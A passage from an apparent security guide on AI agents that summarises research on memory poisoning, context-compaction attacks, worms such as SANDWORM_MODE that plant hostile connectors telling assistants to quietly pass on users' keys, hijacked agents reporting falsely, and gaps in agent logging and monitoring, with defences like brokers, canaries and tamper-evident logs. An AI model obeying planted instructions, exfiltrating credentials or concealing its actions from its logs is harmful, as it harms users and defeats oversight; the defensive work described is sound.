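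Finally, the agent tries to upload the logs. An egress allowlist can block the connection, or a broker can ask the developer to authorise it. These controls work even if nobody has noticed that the memory was poisoned.

### Write rates and later use in six models

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the writing, retrieval and use of poisoned memories separately on six models. They hid attacks in news articles, legal filings, code and other ordinary documents, using a reusable template refined by automated search. Of their 700 test cases, 500 were designed to change how the assistant talks to its user, for example by making it favour a brand, and 200 were designed to change its actions, such as where it sends files.

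They tested one design in which the model saves memories itself with a tool, and another in which a separate manager program reads the conversation and selects what to keep. They then removed the document, started a new session and gave the agent a fresh task. The table covers the attacks on actions. Its last column counts only tasks that were related to the planted memory and in which that memory had reached the model.

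| Model | Written when the model saves | Written when a manager saves | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |

Claude rarely wrote the poisoned memory, but in most cases it acted on the memory once it was there. Its protection therefore comes mostly from not writing the entry, and it would be much less protected if the entry arrived another way, such as from a different model that shares the memory store.

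The system retrieved the planted memory for 94–98% of related tasks but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. With all steps counted, the attack produced the attacker's intended action in 3–66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

The harness also affects how often a model saves a planted memory. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every one in a set-up modelled on its own product, but fewer in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a sample of attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 planted the memory on each. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded in testing, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

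### Differences between agents and memory systems

Dash and colleagues held the model constant and compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 test cases. OpenClaw wrote the attacker's content to memory in 34% of cases on average, and Hermes in 67%. When the content was written, it affected a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes.

Hermes saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model runs a search. So the features that help an agent remember useful things also make it easier to poison. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and the rates may differ on other models. In several domains, the test also labeled the hostile text as untrusted, which a real web page would not do.

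*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) varied the memory system instead. It ran series of ordinary office, travel, banking and chat tasks, planted one hostile text in a tool's output during the first session, and tracked the later sessions. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on series that stay within one domain. For the last column, an automated search tuned the hostile text to each memory system.

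| Memory system | Text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks with the harmful act | Same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti stored the text almost every time but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, it had stored an exact copy of the attack, but its search returned short facts that did not include the attack.

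The poison also spread within memory. An agent that obeyed the planted text might record what it had done, creating a new entry with the same instruction. In about 40% of later A-MEM sessions that retrieved the poison, at least one retrieved copy was not the original. With tuned text, this rose to about 63%. Deleting only the first bad entry would therefore often fail to remove the poison.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues repeated a mixed-domain version after loading about 50 earlier conversations into memory. The harmful act then occurred in 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, the highest rate of any system tested, and never with Letta. But with Memora, the act still occurred at least once in 45% of runs. This per-run figure is more relevant for harms such as the theft of a key, where one success is enough.

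### Why a stored entry may do no harm

A poisoned entry does harm only if three things happen:

P(harmful act) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

An agent may never retrieve a poisoned entry about invoices when the user asks about holidays. If it does retrieve the entry, the model may treat it as irrelevant or refuse to follow it. The agent may also lack the tool or permission needed to carry out the entry's instruction.

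An attack's overall success rate doesn't show whether protection came from the agent not saving the malicious entry or from the saved entry not taking effect later. Dash and colleagues tested two attacks on OpenClaw. When they used a plain command to remember something, the agent saved the entry in 18% of cases, and 44% of the saved entries took effect. When they used a command to be carried out only after the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes", the agent saved the entry in 68% of cases, but only 14% of those entries took effect. The overall success rates were similar, at 8.1% and 9.4%, but the second attack left almost four times as many bad entries in memory. Any change that made OpenClaw retrieve more from memory would cause more of those entries to do harm.

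Leong's experiments show that a low rate of harm can be misleading. The user asked an agent to find company compliance rules and save them, and one document falsely said that all outgoing mail must be copied to an outside address. After two harmless sessions, the user asked for a draft of a status email. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent mail to the attacker in 40 runs each, but they sent almost no mail at all because the user had requested only a draft. When Leong supplied the text and asked the agent to send it, the three models sent it to the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

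The headline attack success rates in these papers are not comparable, because success is defined differently in each. Dash and colleagues count a write to memory as a success, Yang and colleagues count a harmful act in the first session, and Leong counts sending the email.

### Recording where each entry came from

Dash and colleagues recommend recording the origin of every entry so that the harness can treat a web page's claim differently from the user's. The harness has to do this itself because the model cannot reliably tell its sources apart.

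Labeling a memory entry with its origin is easy when the entry is copied from one page but hard when the model composes it after reading ten. A cautious harness would label such a note with the origin of the least trusted text in the context. But then almost every memory from an agent that browses all day would be labeled untrusted, and its user would be tempted to ignore the label. A trusted origin also doesn't guarantee that an entry is true, since a repository the user trusts may contain a README that a stranger edited.

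### Keeping facts apart from permissions

An agent's memory should provide information without granting permissions. On the laptop, the memory file might record which command runs the tests. But the broker should ignore any entry that waives confirmation for pushes to the pipeline's repository, and take that rule only from settings the agent cannot write. A poisoned entry could then still mislead the model, but it could not widen the agent's permissions.

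The separation fails when a false claim steers an action that the agent is already allowed to take. Dash and colleagues describe a document that presents re-entering a password on a certain site as normal network policy. The document grants no permissions and contains no instructions, but an agent that believes it could direct its user to the attacker's page.

### Reviewing writes

Injection filters are a poor substitute for reviewing content when it is written. Dash and colleagues tested four filters on memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or other telltale patterns, but only 42.5% of those that looked like plain facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help.

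Warnings to the model work better, but results vary between models. Pulipaka and colleagues combined a warning against saving memories from outside text with markers around that text. Against attacks adapted to this defence, it reduced the rate of conversational memory writes to 3% or less on four of the six models, but the rate was still 26% on GPT-5.4 and 56% on DeepSeek V4-Pro. An optimised warning without markers kept the rate on Kimi K2.6 to 6%, but it rose to 65% when the attack was adapted to the warning.

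A person can also review writes, with the usual risk of fatigue. This is most practical for a short memory file that rarely changes. The agent could propose changes, and the laptop's developer could read them once a week, before any later session loads them. But for up to a week, the agent may then repeat mistakes that a new memory would have prevented.

### Letting entries expire

None of these experiments tests expiry directly. The closest evidence is from Yang and colleagues, who followed some agents through up to 60 sessions. Harmful acts became less common over time with four of the memory systems, but with Letta, which keeps a core of memory permanently in view, the rate stayed at around 15% of tasks. Expiry dates would therefore probably help most in systems that load the same memories every time.

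If memory entries expire, any entry derived from another would have to inherit the original's expiry date. Otherwise, the agent could rewrite a poisoned entry the day before it expires, the harness could treat the result as new, and the poison could last indefinitely. Even with this rule, an attacker needs only one relevant task before the entry expires, and the user loses old memories that were correct.

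### Asking again before a memory leads to an action

The strongest control is to require fresh authorisation when an action depends on a memory rather than on the user's current request. Something outside the model must enforce this requirement for it to work. In one of Leong's tests, the system prompt forbade the agent from emailing any address the user had not given in the current session. The attack still succeeded every time on the seven open models whose results without a defence could be reproduced.

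Leong tested six defences, and only removing the tool for recalling memories stopped the attack on those seven models. In a separate test, this defence failed on three other models, which searched the company documents again, rebuilt the instruction from the original source and sent the mail in 32.5–97.5% of runs. A broker that checks the recipient against the user's request would block both routes, because the check doesn't depend on where the address came from.

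People keep memories so that the agent won't have to ask them again. Requiring fresh authorisation for every action based on a memory would therefore make memories less useful. On the laptop, the developer could let the agent edit the working copy based on its memories without asking, and require fresh authorisation only before it contacts a new outside address, pushes to the pipeline's repository or uses the production key.

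### When a summary erases who said what

Checking an action against the user's request depends on the harness still having an accurate record of that request. In long sessions it may not, because a model writes the summaries that replace older messages. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex. In every case, the program inserted the summary as a message from the user.

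One study examined how summarizing a long session affects Progent, a research system that has a model turn the user's request into a list of permitted actions before any tool runs. Suppose the user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one transaction contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. The session then grows too long and is summarized, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's latest request and permits the payment.

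The summary's position caused the problem. With the summary in the user's place, the new policy allowed the attacker's payment in 17 of 30 banking tests. When the researchers supplied the same kind of summary as a tool's output, the policy allowed the payment in none of 28 tests.

Summaries sometimes include a warning that a passage looks malicious, and this helps. Among summaries that kept the attacker's account number, the policy derived from the summary named that account in 349 of 536 cases without a warning and in 7 of 230 with one. But the models that write summaries rarely flag a false account number that appears as ordinary data. In one test, the user had stated the right account for the rent, and a planted notice gave a different one. The policy derived from the summary accepted the notice's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while the policy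 derived from the user's own words never accepted it.

A better summariser cannot fully solve this. Let p_L be the chance that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system sees only text, with no reliable sign of who wrote it, Fei and colleagues prove that

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the legitimate and forged cases, and TV is the total variation distance between them. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If it is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of legitimate records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the imitation is perfect, the distance is 0 and the system accepts forged records as often as legitimate ones.

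In their remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the policy-writer receives only the user's messages, word for word. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives. A check confirms that the list of messages is complete and in order, so that nobody can replay an old request or leave out a later cancellation. If the check fails, the agent is not allowed to act. In 40 attacked test runs with this design, none of the attacker's actions succeeded.

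Text that the user pastes still counts as the user's, so the design would not have stopped the phishing exercise at Anthropic. It also cannot verify the payee when the user leaves that detail to a document, as in "pay the attached invoice". The payment tests used a simulated bank and do not measure how often Claude Code or Codex would fail. The way those programs store summaries could still mislead any check that reads the user's messages, including Anthropic's auto mode, if the check mistook a summary for a user message.

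Memory files raise the same issue. Fei and colleagues point out that a harness may load a project's instruction file as a user message, even though the agent can edit that file. An attacker who controls the agent for one session could then add text to the file that the agent treats as the user's request in the next session.

### SANDWORM_MODE

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported SANDWORM_MODE, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) that used coding assistants. Its name comes from its code. According to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), it arrived in 19 malicious packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. Raj's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026) adds that the packages had names similar to those of popular packages, including Claude Code's.

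On a developer's machine, the worm collected credentials at once, then waited 48 to 96 hours before unpacking the rest of its code. By then, a security team may no longer have the records linking the new activity to the package. The worm did not wait on servers that build software automatically, which may exist for only a few minutes.

The worm then made two lasting changes. First, it installed a hostile connector in a hidden folder and added it to the configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf. The connector carried instructions for the assistant to quietly read the user's keys and pass them to the connector in a tool call. These assistants load whatever connectors their configuration lists, so the worm did not have to defeat their protections to install it.

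The second change used hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example just before a commit. The worm put infected hooks in a template folder and configured Git to copy that folder into every repository the developer created or downloaded. Hive Pro notes that the copying continues after the developer removes the malicious package. Removing the connector as well would still leave the hooks in place.

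Cleaning the laptop would therefore mean removing the package, the connector and its entry in each assistant's configuration, the Git template, and the hooks in every repository created since the infection. It is easy to miss one, which is a good reason to restore the whole machine to a known-good state. The developer would also have to revoke the keys the worm copied.

If the worm could neither spread nor send out data, it erased every file the user's account could write to. Cutting an infected machine off from the network might trigger this, so the developer needs backups that the account cannot change.

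CrowdStrike, which sells detection software, studied 14 of the worm's behaviours. Only nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough for customer alerts. Developers' normal tools also edit configuration files, commit code and publish packages, so blocking such changes is safer than relying on detecting them. A sandbox that makes assistant and Git settings read-only would have blocked both of the lasting changes if the package had been installed and run inside it.

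### Miasma and its successor

A related worm, Miasma, appeared in June 2026. According to Morphisec, it added entries to a project's settings for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code that ran the worm again each time a developer opened the project. Uninstalling the original package did not remove these entries, because they were stored in the project.

Project settings travel with the repository, so an attacker who uses them to persist can also use them to spread. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, describes a successor called Hades that needs only one stolen GitHub token to commit hostile settings to every repository the token can push to. Some of these settings run without confirmation when a colleague opens the project. Fogel, who works for Pillar Security, reports that the campaign reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June, but that count does not measure how many developers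 opened them.

With the laptop's token, Hades could infect 12 repositories and then the machine of anyone who opened one of them. Besides restricting the token's access, the developer could set the code-hosting site to require a second person's approval for any change to an assistant's settings file. A stolen token alone could not bypass this requirement.

Claude Code's folder-trust prompt helps with a stranger's repository. It probably helps less here, because the hostile commit arrives in a project that the developer already trusts, under a colleague's name. Developers therefore need to review changes to these files as they would review a new program, before they open the updated project in an assistant.

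## Detecting a compromised agent

Limits on files, credentials and connections reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do, but the damage they still allow can grow until somebody notices the compromise. A compromise is hard to notice because the agent uses its own tools and valid credentials. Anthropic points out that when a hostile tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only "a successful, authorized API call". If an attacker uses the example laptop's agent to push a backdoor, the code-hosting site records an ordinary push with the developer's token.

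The agent's own account of its work is no more help. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which attackers generally had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent mail marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

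Participants could read the whole conversation before they wrote an attack, so these rates can't be used to predict real attacks. They do show that a hijacked model can write a convincing report that it worked honestly. Most interfaces also display the agent's tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

### Where the evidence is

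Suppose the laptop's agent reads the cloud key from its file, encodes it and sends it to the attacker's account on the code-hosting site. It also adds a hostile entry to the memory file. The attacker then uses the key from another machine. Five kinds of log could each contain evidence of part of this attack.

**Tool calls.** McKerchar recommends logging every call's time, caller, tool, target, result and parameters, with secrets removed. The laptop's log would show a read of a credentials file followed by an outgoing request, which would be odd in a task about a failing test. But if the agent did both in a script, the log might contain only the command that started the script.

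**Processes and files.** Companies commonly install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors what programs do on a machine. It can record the script opening the credentials file, whatever the agent called the script, and flag unfamiliar programs and writes to sensitive folders. But it doesn't show why a program acts, and a coding agent routinely starts new programs and reads settings. McKerchar adds that containers, temporary virtual machines and unmanaged devices are common gaps in coverage, and that a customer may be unable to install EDR where a vendor hosts the agent.

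**Network traffic.** Monitoring software can raise an alert for a very large upload, a connection at an unusual hour, or a connection to a newly registered domain. This works well for detecting the theft of a whole database, but it would probably miss the theft of the laptop's key, which is tiny and goes to a permitted site. An alert also comes after the data has begun to leave, unless an egress proxy blocks the request.

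**Use of credentials at the service.** If an attacker uses a stolen key from their own machine, the requests appear in the cloud provider's log but not in the laptop's logs. The provider's log would show a valid key used from an unfamiliar address. An attacker who works through the agent doesn't leave this sign, because the requests come from the usual machine. If the agent and the developer share an account, the log also doesn't show which of them made a request.

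**Changes to memory.** A log of memory writes would show the hostile entry and when it was added, which helps whoever cleans the file. Software can flag random-looking text or phrases that resemble instructions, but McKerchar says a careful attacker can write an entry that looks like ordinary information about the user. He considers human review the best current method.

### Logs that the agent cannot change

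An attacker who controls the laptop's agent can edit any log that the developer's account can write. The log therefore belongs on another machine, which accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. A hash chain like the one in Commey's broker makes later changes detectable. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, each entry's hash is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function, i is the entry's number and eᵢ is its content. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and recomputing it breaks the link to entry 41. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash, so operators should regularly copy the latest one to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. A signature also identifies the writer, provided the agent cannot reach the signing key.

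*NovaFabric* (2026) traces such logs to earlier work, including Schneier and Kelsey's method for machines that an intruder may later take over. After each entry, the machine derives a new key with a one-way function and erases the old one. An intruder cannot recover the erased keys, so cannot forge entries written before the takeover. This partly answers Saltzer and Schroeder's worry that an intruder would erase the record of a breach, but it doesn't make later entries trustworthy.

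Valid signatures on an agent's log do not reveal events missing from the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's log contains three emails, all with valid signatures, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

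Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can take a forbidden action without changing the records, no examination of the records can show whether it did, because they are the same either way. The remedy is a second record kept by a system that the agent's actions must pass through, such as the mail gateway.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) tested this remedy. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then made one harness, aider, omit a model's reply or insert an invented sentence as it wrote its log. The log's hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, because the log was falsified as it was written and not altered afterwards.

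One remedy for tampering with the harness's record is to keep a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model and of the programs that ran. In one test, software checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other. It flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of 84 clean ones. On a different set of alterations, a Claude model that read only the harness's record noticed 49% and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. People, judged by the majority of three readers, noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

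The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model requested several tools at once, the SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs.

Comparing the two records detects a false log, but not a hijacked agent. If the agent steals a key and the harness logs the theft accurately, the records match. A second record is most useful for detecting tampered software and for helping investigators establish what happened.

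*Airlock* (2026) keeps separate logs of the connections that the sandbox opens and the traffic that leaves the virtual machine, so the logs also show traffic from outside the sandbox. Logging every network operation is practical, but file requests are far more frequent, and logging each one would take time and storage. *HANSARD* (2026) numbers the entries from each monitoring point, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

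### The monitoring gap in Cowork

Strong isolation can conflict with monitoring. In Cowork, the virtual machine that kept Claude away from the rest of the computer also kept customers' EDR software out. Everything Claude did inside appeared to that software as one opaque process. The software might still have detected an escape onto the host, but it would not have detected the theft of a file from the connected folder.

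In May 2026, Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards and acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring. Its *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream of events to a company's own security tools. The events cover tool calls, approvals, connected folders and errors, and a shared identifier links the events that followed from one prompt.

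The stream is still only a partial substitute. Cowork exports nothing until an administrator sets a destination, and current versions send only metadata unless the company turns on content capture. With metadata alone, the theft of a key might appear as a command tool that ran successfully for two seconds. Sessions that start on the web or a phone send only metadata even with content capture on. The documented events also describe Claude's tool calls but not the programs those calls start, which EDR would record.

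By default, the software that exports events from local sessions runs on the user's device. Cowork numbers the events, but Anthropic says the numbering restarts whenever a session resumes, so events lost just before a pause would leave no gap in the numbers.

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes another option, in beta for Enterprise customers, in which Anthropic's servers store session transcripts with prompts, responses and tool activity. An agent on a user's computer should not be able to edit these transcripts. They help an investigation, but they don't give a security team the live view of processes that it has on other machines.

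### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and an attacker compromises one. A detector catches 95% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average it raises 0.95 true alarms and 99.99 false ones, or about 105 false alarms for each true one. The chance that a given alarm is real is

P(compromised | alarm) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sessions that are compromised, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions it flags. Here the chance is 0.94%. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff spend more than 17 hours on false alarms for every real one.

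The table varies the detector. All the rates in it are assumptions, including the canary's.

| Detector | Caught | Wrongly flagged | True alarms per 10,000 sessions | False alarms per 10,000 sessions | Chance an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 95% | 1% | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Catches everything | 100% | 1% | 1.00 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.01% | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
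| Canary credential | 30% | 0.0001% | 0.30 | 0.01 | 97% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 makes about half the alarms real, while catching every compromise barely raises that share. One way to cut false alarms is to require two signals at once. If each signal wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions and the two are independent, both will flag the same harmless session only 0.01% of the time. In practice, the signals often aren't independent. A legitimate server migration, for example, reads credentials and uploads a lot of data, so it could easily trigger both.

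A published error rate can be per tool call or per session, and the two can differ greatly. Auto mode's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If errors were independent, it would block at least one call in about a third of sessions with 100 harmless calls.

A larger share of the same detector's alarms are real when compromise is more common. If 1 in 100 sessions is compromised, almost half of the first detector's alarms are real. So a company that has found one hijacked agent could reasonably start checking alarms it would normally ignore, beginning with those from sessions that read the same hostile page.

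### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake secret with no legitimate use. The developer might leave a fake cloud key on the laptop and have the service that issued it raise an alarm whenever anyone tries to use it. The alarm works even if the attacker copies the key and uses it from another machine. If every machine has a different canary, the alarm also identifies which machine leaked it.

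The weakness is that an attacker may use only the real key. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple model in which an attacker picks one of m real credentials and k canaries at random:

P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the alarm fails when the attacker picks a canary. With the laptop's two real credentials, three canaries and a β of 1%, the chance of detection is 59%. It is higher if the attacker tries every credential, and close to zero if a settings file names the key that the cloud tools use.

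An attacker may also recognise that a canary is fake. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) generated canaries that use an organisation's own server and project names. Simulated scanners flagged 13% of these and 39.1% of generic ones. But the study provides little evidence about real attackers, because it scored only 32 canaries of each kind and calculated even its "human acceptance" measure with a formula that rewards organisation-specific names.

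Legitimate software occasionally reads or uses a canary. An agent may read one while searching a project for a setting, so the alarm should go off only when a canary is used. A scanner that tests whether leaked keys still work would still set it off, and so might an agent that tries every other key it can find after its login fails. The agent's case is arguably not a false alarm, because an owner should want to know that an agent is using keys nobody gave it.

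### Decoys and automatic revocation in *Optional Traps*

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys against agents trying to steal records from a mock online service. The service had one deliberate flaw, a debugging page that revealed a real key. In the first trial, the decoys were elsewhere on the service, and the attacking agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

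Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the page the attacker was going to visit anyway. He ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions with a small 4-billion-parameter model. The middle condition is the control that separates the effect of the decoy from that of closing the leak.

| Condition | Debugging page | Sessions with records stolen | Sessions with attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
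| Hardened | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened with decoy | Returns a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak stopped the theft with or without the decoy. The decoy added an alarm and an automatic 15-minute ban on the client that used the canary. In the remaining session, the agent presented some other invalid key, so the ban never took effect. The prompt told the agent where to look and where the records were, so the test doesn't measure how well agents find decoys. With only 20 sessions, the results are also compatible with a true theft rate of up to about 16% in either hardened condition.

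In a separate test on Google Cloud, an attacker with a valid key logged in to a decoy server, which triggered an alert. The service refused the attacker's next request for the records within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This is one observation, so the delay could be quite different on a busy system.

The most useful result for anyone who runs agents was a false alarm in one exploratory run. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt, but it fetched the debugging page, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost its access. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it contradicts the assumption that only attackers touch decoys. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse.

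### Attacking agents and hijacked agents

Ghifiardi's attackers started outside the service and had to search for a key, but a hijacked agent on the laptop already has the production key and the push token. An injected instruction may also name the exact file to steal, as the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise did, and a canary in another folder would then not detect the theft.

If the developer moves the real cloud key into a broker, the usual credentials file can hold a canary instead, so an attacker who looks there steals a fake key. The developer has to set up the cloud provider's own tools to use the broker, because otherwise they will use the canary during ordinary work and set off false alarms.

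Banning works less well as a response to a compromised agent than to an outside attacker. Banning an attacker does not harm the service, but cutting off one's own agent stops the user's work, and also locks out the user if the two share a credential. Cowork avoids the lockout by giving each session its own token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's. The tests also used small models, with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

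### Detecting credential theft from a model's activations

Logs record what an agent did. Chauhan and Revankar tried to detect credential theft before the model produced any text, by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing its input. They put credentials in a model's context along with either a harmless request or an attempt to extract the credentials.

The method looks at the end of the prompt. In these models, the computation at each position can use only earlier text, so the positions that hold a key cannot reflect a request that comes after it. For each of the last quarter of the model's layers, the researchers averaged the activations at the final positions into a list of numbers z and measured how far it was from normal:

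d = √( Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / (σⱼ² + λ) )

Here μⱼ and σⱼ² are the average and variance of each number over 500 harmless prompts, and λ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. A small neural network then turns the distances from all these layers into a verdict.

On Qwen-2.5 7B, an open model, the detector scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. It still worked when the attacker asked for the key in an encoded form, which defeats many searches of the output text. In a broader test, it caught 88% of attacks, compared with 30% for a search of the output for canary text. Combining all the study's methods caught 94% of attacks but wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the combination would raise about 190 false alarms for each attack it caught.

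Chauhan and Revankar call these controlled laboratory results and ask for independent replication. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a closed model's provider could use it but its customers could not.

For agents, the study's most important limitation is that it excluded credentials passed in tool-call arguments, which the paper calls "a severe structural blind spot". An agent on the laptop would most likely send the key out through a tool call rather than write it in a reply. It could also run a command that uploads the credentials file directly, so that the key's value would never enter the model's context or leave a trace in its activations. Chauhan and Revankar recommend checking tool-call arguments for canaries and leaked data before the harness runs them. This would catch a key written into a command, but not a command that only names the file.

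## Stopping the agent, revoking its access and restoring a clean state

Besides closing the agent, responders have to revoke stolen keys, clean up poisoned memory files and stop any programs left running. Doing these things in the wrong order can destroy evidence or give the attacker a new key.

### The order of work

Suppose the cloud provider warns the laptop's developer that someone has used the production key from an unfamiliar address. In most cases the developer should work through seven steps:

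1. Isolate the machine. Cutting the laptop off from the network stops a hijacked agent from sending out more data or pushing more code. The laptop should stay switched on, because switching it off erases the list of running programs and open connections.
2. Preserve evidence. The developer copies that list, the session transcripts, the memory file and the assistants' settings to another disk before changing any of them. The date of a hostile memory entry, for example, later helps to show which backups are clean.
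3. Revoke credentials from a clean device. Every key and token that the laptop could reach has to stop working. Malware on the laptop could hijack a login to the cloud provider's website, so the developer does this elsewhere.
4. Remove persistence, such as a startup item, a Git hook, a connector or a hostile memory entry.
5. Restore the files, settings and memory from a known-good state.
6. Verify that the old credentials fail, that nothing unexpected starts after a reboot, and that the agent behaves normally.
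7. Return access in stages, beginning with whatever would do least harm if the cleaning had missed something.

The developer removes hostile items before restoring files because a hostile program that is still running could alter the restored files. Erasing the whole machine and reinstalling everything from trusted sources combines both steps and is safer when the list of hostile items may be incomplete.

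Revoking a credential and replacing it are separate steps, though people often call both "rotation". The developer should revoke the laptop's key at once but put a new one on the laptop only after cleaning it. Otherwise the malware can steal the new key while the developer believes the problem is over. A second laptop with the same editor account may not be clean either, because some editors synchronise extensions between a user's machines and may have copied the trojan to it.

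In this example the attacker is already using the key from another machine, so isolating the laptop won't stop them. Two people could isolate the laptop and revoke the key at the same time, but a developer working alone should revoke the key first, from a phone if necessary.

### Malware that reacts to isolation

The worm SANDWORM_MODE erased its victim's files when it could neither spread nor send out data. Disconnecting the network could trigger the erasure, and revoking the tokens that the worm used to spread might contribute to it, which is a reason to change the order of the response steps.

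It is safest to freeze an infected machine before cutting off any of its access. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the host can pause it, which stops every program inside before the malware can react and keeps the contents of memory for investigators. If the agent runs directly on a laptop, there is no equally good option. The developer can cut the power, which protects the files but loses the evidence in memory. The developer should then copy the disk using another computer, because the malware might resume when the laptop starts.

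At the start of an incident, people rarely know whether the malware can wipe files. A developer with a recent backup that the laptop cannot alter can reasonably disconnect the laptop from the network and accept that risk. Without such a backup, cutting the power first is probably better, because the evidence is usually worth less than the only copy of the work.

### ARTEX and the time available

An attacker may need only minutes. ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing, appeared on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. Its operator only has to describe a goal. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* explains that one agent breaks the goal into milestones, a planner hands out short tasks, and worker agents carry them out on a real command line. The workers' findings go into a shared record, which prompts the planner to issue more tasks, so the attack can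 move to its next stage without waiting for a person.

ARTEX's author closed the project in October, but it already had more than 12,000 forks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers had used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Anyone with such a secret can act as the application inside the organisation that uses it, and the attackers' agents did so. In the five-minute case mentioned earlier, which comes from this investigation, an agent went from searching GitHub to taking data from a vault of cloud keys. According to GitGuardian's article for Help Net Security, a batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface.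 The agent corrected the requests and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

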